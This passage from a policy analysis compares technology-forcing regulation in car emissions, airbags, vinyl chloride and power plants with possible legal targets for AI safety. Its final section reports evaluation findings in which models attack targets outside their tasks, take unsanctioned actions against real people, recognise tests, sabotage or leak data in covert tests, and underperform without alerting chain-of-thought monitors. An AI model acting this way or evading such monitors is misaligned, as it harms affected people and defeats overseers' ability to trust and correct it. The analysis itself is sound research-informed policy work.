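The Under Secretary's own view of section 3(b) of the FRONTIER Act would therefore carry less weight than it once did. If the Under Secretary used the section to keep dangerous models off the market, a judge would decide independently whether "minimum requirements" for a company's framework could go that far. The Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). An ambitious technology-forcing rule would be more open to that objection than one that copied existing practice, so a legislature that wants to force technology should say so explicitly in the statute.

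*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a different problem, whether Congress had given away too much of its power. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service, and a private company estimates how much the subsidies will cost. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because Congress had set a general policy and limits for the Commission to follow. The Court also upheld the private company's role, because the Commission supervised the company and kept the final decision.

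The challengers in the 2023 aircraft case did not argue that section 231 gave the EPA too much power, so the D.C. Circuit left that question open. *Consumers' Research* makes that argument harder to win against either section 231 or the FRONTIER Act. The bill gives the Under Secretary no precise safety level for frameworks, but it defines them as protocols for managing catastrophic risk and lists what they must cover. A court would probably find that guidance sufficient, though the Supreme Court has said that Congress must give more when a power affects the whole economy.

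The decision also suggests how Congress could make an IVO's findings binding. If a private verifier could stop a release on its own, a developer could object that Congress had handed government power to a private company. The law would be safer from that objection if the verifier made a recommendation and a government official reviewed the evidence and gave any order to stop the release.

### Fixed editions and future ones

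The aircraft rule survived the delegation challenge partly because the EPA knew exactly what it was adopting. An agency that adopts a fixed edition of a standard can read it, invite comments on it and defend it in court. If the agency instead promises to adopt whatever the outside body writes next, that body can change the law without any further decision by the government.

Federal agencies often save space by referring to a published standard instead of printing it in full, a practice called incorporation by reference. The Office of the Federal Register must approve the reference, and its rules limit the approval to one edition. If the standards body revises the text, the agency normally has to amend its regulation to adopt the new version.

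In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the appeals court in Washington came close to deciding whether an international body may make law for the United States. The countries in the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had made later decisions limiting the use of a pesticide. The court refused to treat those decisions as binding American law, partly because doing so would have raised serious doubts about giving an international body that power.

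A rule that adopts a fixed edition of an outside standard can be out of date from the start, as the 2007 aircraft case shows. ICAO approved tighter limits on oxides of nitrogen in 1999, but the EPA did not adopt them until November 2005. By then ICAO had approved limits about 12% tighter. The EPA said it had no time to study the newer limits because it had already missed the date when the 1999 limits were due to take effect. The court upheld the rule anyway. A six-year delay would be much more serious for frontier AI, where test methods can become outdated within months.

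A legislature could reduce the delay by requiring the agency to review each new edition within 60 days and publish a decision to accept or reject it. The agency would remain responsible for the rule, and developers could comment before a change took effect. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of the framework regulations would be slower, but the bill also allows updates between reviews.

The bill's standard of "widely-accepted" practices changes as practice does, but it does not give any particular organisation the power to change it. The government and the courts would decide what counts as widely accepted. A clause requiring developers to follow the Frontier Model Forum's current guidance would let an association of large developers write binding rules for their smaller rivals. The Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a law let most of the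 coal industry set hours and wages for the rest.

### The American preference for existing standards

When a statute leaves the choice open, other laws encourage regulators to use existing standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies such as ISO, whose procedures are open to interested parties and prevent any one group from dominating. An agency may use something else if the existing standard would conflict with the law or be "impractical", but its head must explain the decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House.

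OMB's Circular A-119 tells agencies how to apply the act. It treats a standard as impractical if, among other things, it would be ineffective or would not meet the agency's needs. It leaves agencies free to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection the public should have. Once an agency has set the required level, it should look for existing ways to test whether companies meet it.

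This division of work would suit frontier AI. The act's definition of technical standards includes management practices, so Commerce would need a good reason to write its own rules for record-keeping and internal audits instead of using ISO/IEC 42001. That standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be, but Commerce could set a limit itself and then use a suitable consensus standard, if one existed, to test whether models meet it.

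The preference also does not cover developers' own frameworks or the Frontier Model Forum's publications, because these have not been through an open process in which other interests had a fair say. An agency could still learn from them, but the act would not require it to adopt them.

Developers would have difficulty enforcing the preference in court because Circular A-119 is a White House instruction to agencies and creates no new right to sue. The D.C. Circuit dismissed part of the states' case against the EPA for a similar reason. The states had accused the agency of ignoring two executive orders, but both orders expressly ruled out enforcement in court.

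### The WTO rule

International trade law contains a similar preference. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to mandatory rules about product characteristics or production methods. Governments must use a relevant international standard as a basis for such rules if one exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security.

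The main case on this rule is *EC–Sardines* (2002). European law allowed companies to use the name "sardines" only for a species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let companies sell other species under names such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its law, because the two contradicted each other. It also held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate for the other country's aims, and that Peru had done so.

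A country with a strict frontier AI law would have a good answer to a complaint based on ISO/IEC 42001. If the law aimed to prevent models from helping people make biological weapons, the standard would be ineffective because it lets each company choose its own acceptable risk.

Some of the other benchmarks would probably not count as international standards. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to all WTO members. The network of government institutes has ten members, and the G7 is a small group by design. A legislature could still find their texts persuasive, but Article 2.4 would probably not require anyone to use them.

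The rule also might not cover frontier models, because the agreement applies to goods and excludes services. A robot containing an AI model is a good, but a developer that lets customers use a model on its computers over the internet is probably supplying a service. The status of downloadable models is unclear, because WTO members have argued since the late 1990s about how to classify downloaded software. Even if a model counts as a product, a duty to publish a company framework may not be a rule about that product's characteristics.

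Services fall under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has a weaker rule on international standards. The WTO must take those standards into account when it judges certain national rules, but only in sectors that a country has agreed to open to foreign suppliers. American developers could not sue under either agreement, because American law lets only governments enforce WTO rules.

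## Has technology forcing worked in other industries?

A regulator with the power to force technology still has to judge whether forcing will work. The American record suggests that it often does, but later than planned and sometimes with weaker standards than legislators first demanded. Most of the evidence comes from pollution and vehicle safety rules. Aircraft rules add little evidence, because the EPA has mostly copied limits that existing engines and planes could already meet.

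### The demand for 90% cleaner cars

Federal car emission standards also followed technology at first, because a 1965 law let officials set only limits that existing technology could meet. A carmaker that invented a better device would therefore have given officials grounds to require it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. California had tried the same approach to standards. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), carmakers there used none of four devices that independent developers had designed, and many of those developers left the field.

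On 31 December 1970 Congress switched to technology forcing by amending the Clean Air Act to require cuts of at least 90% in new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. No carmaker had a system ready for mass production. In early 1972 the EPA collected results from 500 test cars, and only one had met the 1975 limits. None had met them after 50,000 miles, the distance for which the law required the controls to keep working.

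Congress had allowed for the possibility that the companies could not meet the 1975 limits. The EPA could suspend the limits for one year if a suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had tried in good faith, and they had shown that effective technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent study, also had to have found no such technology.

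### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Five manufacturers applied for the extra year, including Ford, General Motors and the truck maker International Harvester. In May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused because he predicted from the test data that the companies could comply in time. Four of them challenged his decision in court.

In the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal agreed with the EPA on the main legal question. General Motors had argued that technology was "available" only if it already existed when a company applied for the suspension. Leventhal held that the EPA could count improvements that engineers would probably make before production started. The agency could also keep the limits even if drivers had fewer models and engines to choose from, as long as the industry could meet basic demand for new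 cars.

The EPA lost because its prediction was unreliable. It had multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions the EPA used a factor of 0.80, which meant that the controls would improve with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's, which is over the limit. The EPA never explained the difference. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of catalyst, so the EPA took emissions from GM cars without converters and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them.

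Leventhal therefore divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce their test results. Once the results showed failure, the EPA had to show that its more optimistic method was sound.

Leventhal also compared the harm from wrongly refusing a suspension with the harm from wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued that a wrong refusal was easier to correct, since the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. Leventhal thought this would punish Ford, which was ahead of General Motors on emission controls. The controls made cars drive worse, so if the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute to save General Motors, Ford would be left selling worse cars than its rival because it had taken the law seriously. He thought an unnecessary one-year suspension would do only modest harm, because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide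 than uncontrolled cars.

The court sent the decision back. Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975, as Time reported that spring. The national limits were 1.5 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 15 for carbon monoxide, slightly stricter than the 1.6 and 19 that Ford had proposed.

### When carmakers met the targets

Most manufacturers met the interim limits with catalytic converters, in which metals such as platinum turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Lead in petrol ruins these metals, and carmakers could not have solved that problem alone, so the EPA also ordered fuel companies to make nearly lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974.

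Congress and the EPA repeatedly postponed the final limits. By December 1973 senators were debating whether to add one more year or two, according to the Congressional Record (1973). Congress added a year in 1974, and the EPA added another in 1975, partly because its administrator feared that converters were producing a harmful mist of sulphuric acid. By the summer of 1977 carmakers were preparing 1978 models that would have broken the law, and Congress postponed the limits again.

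| Pollutant | Limit set under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Took effect in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Congress eased the limit to 1.0 for 1981; a further 60% cut began in 1994 |

The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the first catalytic converters to 1975 and the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, to 1981. The industry was five or six years late on two pollutants and about eighteen years late on the third. The EPA later estimated that the equipment for the 90% cut in emissions cost about $746 per car.

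A law can force a new technology without achieving the goal legislators wanted it for. Cleaner new cars did not immediately produce clean air, because old cars stayed on the road and other sources also polluted. The 1970 law set a separate deadline of 31 May 1977 for meeting national air quality standards, but Downing and Brady note that most urban areas were still violating those standards that summer.

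### What the patents show

In *Forcing technological change* (2010), Lee, Veloso and colleagues combined patent records with expert interviews, engineers' conference papers and learning curves, which track how a technology improves as producers gain experience. They concluded that the strict standards played an important part in forcing innovation and determining its direction. Component suppliers produced much of the innovation in the 1970s, and carmakers gradually took the lead.

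In a companion study, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) searched American patents by keyword and technical class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones. They found 2,098 patents on car emission control with application dates from 1970 to 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when they rose again as California and then Congress prepared stricter limits. The timing is good evidence that regulation mattered, because a steady advance in car technology would not have produced two peaks with a long gap between them.

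The team then tested whether patenting followed the strictness of the rules, allowing for the general level of car patenting. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car in earlier years. More advanced controls usually add to a car's cost, so this measure partly reflects the innovation it is supposed to explain. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since they vary widely in quality and companies do not patent everything. The study found that forcing had induced innovation and made American firms more innovative relative to foreign rivals, though the published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), describes that lead as temporary.

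### Whether companies believed the deadline

Patent counts do not show why some companies tried harder than others. Gerard and Lave (2005) examined that question in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, a case study of how the government carried out the 1970 law. According to a summary of the study by Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the regulators would enforce the law.

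Chrysler had some reason for doubt. The EPA could in theory have blocked sales of cars that failed the limits, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and Leventhal wrote that the agency would "undoubtedly" never use that power. In practice, companies that missed the deadline usually got a new one. But the postponements came with interim limits, so a company that did nothing still could not have sold its cars.

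Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the emission rules with a safety rule for the same carmakers. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed that new cars protect people in a crash without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags. The final rule set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the others. Airbags took far longer to spread than catalytic converters. In earlier work, Gerard and Lave attributed this to the airbag rule being less credible. The road safety agency could postpone its own rule, whereas the EPA needed Congress to approve long delays, so carmakers had more to gain from lobbying the safety agency.

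Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that that explanation treats each technology as a "black box" and assumes the industry had suitable versions of both by the deadlines. A company may have a working airbag and still need years of work with suppliers to fit it into a car. The two explanations are compatible, and with only two cases it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

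### The crash-test dummy

The airbag rule also faced a legal problem that the emission limits had avoided. It required a car to protect a dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour. Several carmakers sued, arguing that the technology was not ready, that seat belts protected people better, and that the test was not as objective as the law required.

In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit rejected the carmakers' first two arguments. It held that the agency could require companies to develop new technology without waiting for someone to perfect a device. But it agreed with the carmakers about the test.

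The agency had relied on Recommended Practice J963, a Society of Automotive Engineers text, instead of designing its own dummy. The Sixth Circuit explained in a later case that a dummy defined this way was not objective. The text allowed the neck to be stiff or flexible, for example, which changed the forces on the head. The same car could pass with one dummy and fail with another, even if both met the specification. An engineer could not design for such a test, and a company whose car failed could attribute the failure to the dummy.

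The court sent the rule back, and in 1973 the agency adopted a detailed specification based on a dummy that General Motors had developed, too late to keep the original deadline. After many more reversals, federal law required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. The agency had set an ambitious result but borrowed an industry dummy specification that was too loose to measure it. That problem caused only a small part of the delay, but it shows how an outside benchmark can defeat a technology-forcing rule.

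### The "impossible" limit on vinyl chloride

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. They had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The federal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was then 500 parts per million. By October the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued a new limit of 1 part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

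PVC manufacturers said that no known technology could meet OSHA's limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride gas and that plants would have to close. In 1975 the Second Circuit ruled against them, holding that OSHA could require technology that companies had yet to develop. Within a few years most of the industry had complied and was still making PVC. Companies sealed leaks, opened their reactors less often for cleaning, and removed leftover gas from the plastic before drying it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later found that compliance had cost about a quarter of what OSHA had expected.

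If a plant could not reach the limit with better equipment, the rule let it stay open while its engineers kept working on the problem, but it had to get as close as it could and give workers respirators. The task was also probably easier than cleaning car exhaust, since chemical engineers already understood leaks and gas recovery.

### California's electric cars

The industry's warnings were more accurate in California. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of the seven largest carmakers' new cars in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The rule did not name a technology, but only battery cars had any chance of meeting it by 1998.

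An expert panel told the California Air Resources Board in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready in time to meet its electric-car quotas, and in 1996 the board dropped every quota before 2003. In return, carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road as demonstrations. The board later gave partial credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars, and after carmakers sued, it rewrote the 2003 requirement as well. Electric and plug-in cars did not reach a tenth of California's new-car sales until around 2021.

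Carmakers had eight years' notice, but they did not control the most important part, the battery. Much of the progress came from lithium-ion batteries, which companies had first developed for consumer electronics. The rule also depended on buyers, who could choose a petrol car if they disliked an electric car's short range. They could not choose a dirtier model under the converter rule, because every new car had a converter.

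The mandate failed to force the technology by 1998 or 2003, but it may have helped in the long run, because it kept some research going and let companies that later made electric cars sell credits to those that did not.

### Power stations and scrubbers

The 1970 law also led to limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations. The first, in 1971, capped emissions per unit of fuel energy. A company could meet it by burning coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which washes the gas out of the smoke. Congress changed the approach in 1977, and from 1979 the EPA required new plants to remove 70 to 90% of the sulphur dioxide whatever coal they burned, so even a plant with very clean coal needed a scrubber.

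Sulphur dioxide regulation encouraged work on scrubbers. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated more invention in sulphur dioxide control than public research spending did. They also found that the strictness of regulation shaped which technical paths engineers followed.

But requiring a particular device also narrows the search for better technology. Plant owners had little reason to look for cheaper ways of using low-sulphur coal, because they needed a scrubber whichever coal they burned. Inventors had little reason to make scrubbers remove more pollution than the rule required. The economist David Popp found that scrubber inventions patented before 1990 reduced operating costs but did not increase the share of pollution removed. In 1990 Congress created a market in pollution permits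 and let companies choose how to cut emissions. Inventions patented later improved removal, and many plants switched to low-sulphur coal.

### What would have happened anyway?

These cases do not show how often forcing works. Researchers tend to study rules that became famous, and the same successes recur, including the converter and the replacement of ozone-destroying gases in spray cans. If an agency drops an unrealistic proposal before it takes effect, the proposal leaves no patents and few historians write about it. Collections of warnings that proved wrong have the same bias. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, for example, gathers carmakers' warnings that the standards would stop production, which can show that some warnings were wrong but not how often such warnings are right.

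Some of the technology would have existed without the rules. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation traces the three-way converter to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s, and lists cheaper components and international competition among the reasons carmakers adopted it. But few drivers would have paid hundreds of dollars for a device that mainly cleaned other people's air, so without the rules carmakers would have had little reason to install it. The historian Ann Johnson, writing for Equitable Growth (2016), calls the industry's move into this work "unlikely without regulation".

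The best evidence on this point comes from Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* found that new American cars' emissions per mile had fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. Using half a century of data and several research designs, it concluded that the standards had caused most of the fall. This is strong evidence that the rules cut car emissions, but it does not separate the effect of the 1970 deadlines from the effect of the many milder standards before and after them.

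### Conditions for success

The successful rules set a result that an inspector could measure, such as grams per mile or parts per million, which left little room for argument about whether a company had complied. The airbag rule lacked such a measure until the agency fixed its crash-test dummy. Congress also failed to set one in 1838, when it told inspectors to check that steamboat boilers were safe without defining "safe". Inspectors applied different standards, boilers kept exploding and killing people, and in 1852 Congress required a pressure test. The scrubber case shows that the measure should also reward any method that reduces the harm.

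Companies also have to believe that the deadline will hold. They are more likely to invest if postponing it requires a new law, or at least a public decision with stated reasons, than if the regulator can postpone it quietly. The deadline must also allow enough time for the development needed. Carmakers could adapt existing catalysts within a few years, but eight years were not enough to produce a good battery.

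A deadline is more credible if the law allows exceptions, because everybody knows that the government will not close a major industry. Leventhal made this argument about the one-year suspension, which let Congress insist on a strict limit without risking a shutdown. The exceptions have to be narrow. The car law required proof of good faith, the EPA attached interim limits to the delay, and OSHA required respirators. The regulator should also decide whether to grant an exception before companies commit to production, or it will penalise the company that prepared for the deadline.

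Technology forcing works better when somebody outside the regulated companies can profit from a solution. The leading holders of emission patents included the catalyst maker Engelhard and the glass and ceramics company Corning, which stood to gain from rules that carmakers opposed. A foreign rival can also help. In late 1972 Honda showed the EPA an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for American carmakers to call the limits impossible. But outside suppliers are not always necessary, since Goodrich, one of the regulated companies, developed some of the best controls for vinyl chloride.

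Finally, the regulator needs enough expertise to check claims of impossibility, since regulated companies know most about their own technology and have an interest in sounding pessimistic. In 1972 the EPA subpoenaed data from eight manufacturers that had not asked for a suspension, and from companies that made catalysts and other emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency built its own technical knowledge through the suspension hearings that followed. The agency also needed that knowledge to check its own optimism, because its first prediction had relied on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car.

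## Could a law force better AI safety techniques?

The EPA's car rules set emissions limits in grams per mile. A law that forced better AI safety techniques would need similar measures, and the available ones vary widely in quality. Testers can measure fairly well how hard it is to misuse a model. They can also count how often a model acts without permission, though the count depends heavily on the test. Measures of the readability of a model's reasoning are newer and easier to misread, and there is no good public measure of how well a developer protects a model from theft. A legislature could therefore set demanding targets for some risks much sooner than for others.

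### How hard a model is to misuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. One useful measure is how long a skilled team takes to find one. AISI has found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it has tested. But for biological misuse, the time it needed rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, describes an improvement from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. That is still far short of the 1,000 hours in the hypothetical duty on biological weapons.

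Davies also found that a model's general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the gains to effort and investment, such as separate programs that flag harmful exchanges. If he is right, greater capability alone will not make models hard to misuse, but developers that spend more on safeguards can expect better results. Misuse is therefore a good candidate for a law that forces better safety techniques.

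The measure can mislead if the law defines it too narrowly. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harms. The result also depends on the testers, because a weak team makes a model look safe and a team that has broken several earlier models will work faster on the next one. A law would have to specify the team's experience and tools.

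Percentages are even easier to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model that the company began releasing in September. In an internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. The earlier figure was 96.23%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

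1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.21%, an attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. These figures are only exact if attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. Still, a law that sets a percentage should also set the number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan, which used a different set of attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario, estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

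Developers' own rules often don't include numbers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for certain serious cyberattacks. A company can work with that phrase internally, but a court would struggle to decide whether 8.5% counts as robust.

### How hard a model is to steal

A thief who copies a model's parameters (its weights) can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI says it protects saved copies of Astra with encryption and stricter access controls, but it gives no measure of how well these work, so lawmakers have no best result to adopt as a standard.

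A regulator could measure how well a developer protects its model weights by paying a team to try to steal them and recording how far the team gets. A reasonable starting point would be a team like the attacker described in the EU Code, with about ten professionals and €1 million. But even if that team failed, a foreign government with an informant on the staff might still succeed. Publishing the results would also help thieves choose which developers to attack.

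The model itself could steal protected weights. One of OpenAI's tests instructs Astra to secretly carry out sabotage, including transferring such weights, while doing ordinary work in a copy of the company's systems. Security tests would need to cover AI agents that already have legitimate access. Until such tests mature, a law could require known security measures and regular attempted break-ins, with confidential reports to the regulator. These requirements would mostly follow existing technology rather than force companies to develop new technology.

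### How often a model acts without permission

OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, but Astra never did. In simulated office work, the share of runs with harmful unintended results, such as unauthorised purchases, fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

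AISI's test of Astra gave a less reassuring result. It simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. In September AISI reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Whether Astra counted as safer than Sol under a law would therefore have depended on the test the law named, since Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's test but worse on AISI's.

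The wording of the instructions has also mattered outside simulations. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI, whose models took some of those actions, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. A rate of unauthorised actions means little unless the law also specifies how clearly testers must tell agents what is authorised.

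Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise them as tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* goes further, rejecting any general claim about a model's alignment that rests on scores from everyday tasks. Anthropic also admitted, after its models' cybersecurity incidents, that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment.

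### How readable a model's reasoning is

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second AI system can monitor this reasoning for signs that the model is going to cheat. OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

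OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra tends to write less and to leave out evidence that a monitor needs. It also has more control over what it writes. Testers asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors meant to catch this. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

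A model can score better without being more honest. In one test, models had to secretly leak confidential figures. Monitors that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often than Sol, which OpenAI attributed to Astra hiding the figures more clumsily. A law that rewarded readable reasoning could also backfire if developers trained models to write innocent-sounding thoughts.

OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but has not published that limit. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' fears that other companies will copy Astra's design and take it further, until nobody can read their models' reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the new design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide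 standard.

A law could start by forbidding new models from scoring below Sol. This rule seems technology-following because Sol already exists, but it would force new technology if more capable models naturally need to write less. Developers would then have to invent a way to keep those models' reasoning readable.

### Can research deliver on a deadline?

AI systems may now be able to find some safety techniques quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again.

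The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five evaluations, and the team combined the results so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved on every one. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

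Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that helped with all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on an evaluation the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the humans addressed, after about six hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

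The agents cost about $4 an hour. If results like these hold for the largest models, a developer will find it harder to claim that it needs many years to fix a problem that has good tests. One early sign that they might hold is that Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. But nobody has tested whether these gains last through extensive further training.

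The results are much weaker evidence about problems that lack good tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many tasks whose answers people cannot reliably judge. Automated research on those tasks could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, and a developer might then confidently release a dangerous model. A tight deadline would increase that danger by rewarding developers for quickly accepting a convincing answer.

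### Drafting options

The simplest way to force new technology is to set a fixed target with a deadline and a waiver. This gives developers a clear goal, but a regulator that chooses the wrong number may demand too little or the impossible. Unlike a limit of one part per million of vinyl chloride, a requirement to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack gets harder to meet as the experts get better tools. That may be desirable, since criminals get better tools too, but developers need to know which tools the testers will use. The waiver should also be narrow, as it was for carmakers.

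A law could instead require everybody to match the best performer. Section 112(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act does this for new plants that emit hazardous air pollutants, which must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants need only match the average of the best 12%, or of the best five in a category with fewer than 30 plants. There are so few frontier AI developers that the best five could include some of the worst, so a legislature that borrowed this idea should treat each new model as a new plant.

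The EPA generally works out these minimums one pollutant at a time, and companies complain that the combined minimums describe a "Frankenplant" that nobody has built. An AI law could have the same result if it required both Astra's resistance to jailbreaks and Sol's readable reasoning, since neither model offers both. This might be a good way to force new technology, but legislators should do it deliberately.

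Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, applies the idea to the energy efficiency of cars and appliances. Officials start with the most efficient product on the market, allow for likely progress, and set a target to be met several years later. Air conditioners became about two-thirds more efficient between 1997 and 2004. A manufacturer complies if its products meet the target on average. Averaging would not suit AI safety, because a safe model does not offset the danger of an unsafe one in the way that an efficient air conditioner offsets the electricity used by a wasteful one.

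A state-of-the-art duty, like those in the EU Code, becomes stricter only when researchers find a better method. German nuclear law has a stronger version, which requires the precautions that are necessary according to current science. In its *Kalkar* decision of 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that the authorities must refuse a licence if engineers cannot yet provide such a precaution. A similar rule for AI would clearly force new safety technology, but experts disagree much more about which precautions a frontier model needs than about which ones a nuclear plant needs.

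A benefit-against-risk test, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, can also demand new safeguards, but it tolerates more risk from more useful models.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must prove its case, and the regulator can reject it. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A chatbot's developer might claim that nobody can get substantial help from the chatbot with a biological weapon. The developer would have to support that claim with the results of attacks by experts, evidence that its filters work, and a plan for fixing any weakness it discovers later.

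A safety case fails if the people who write it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

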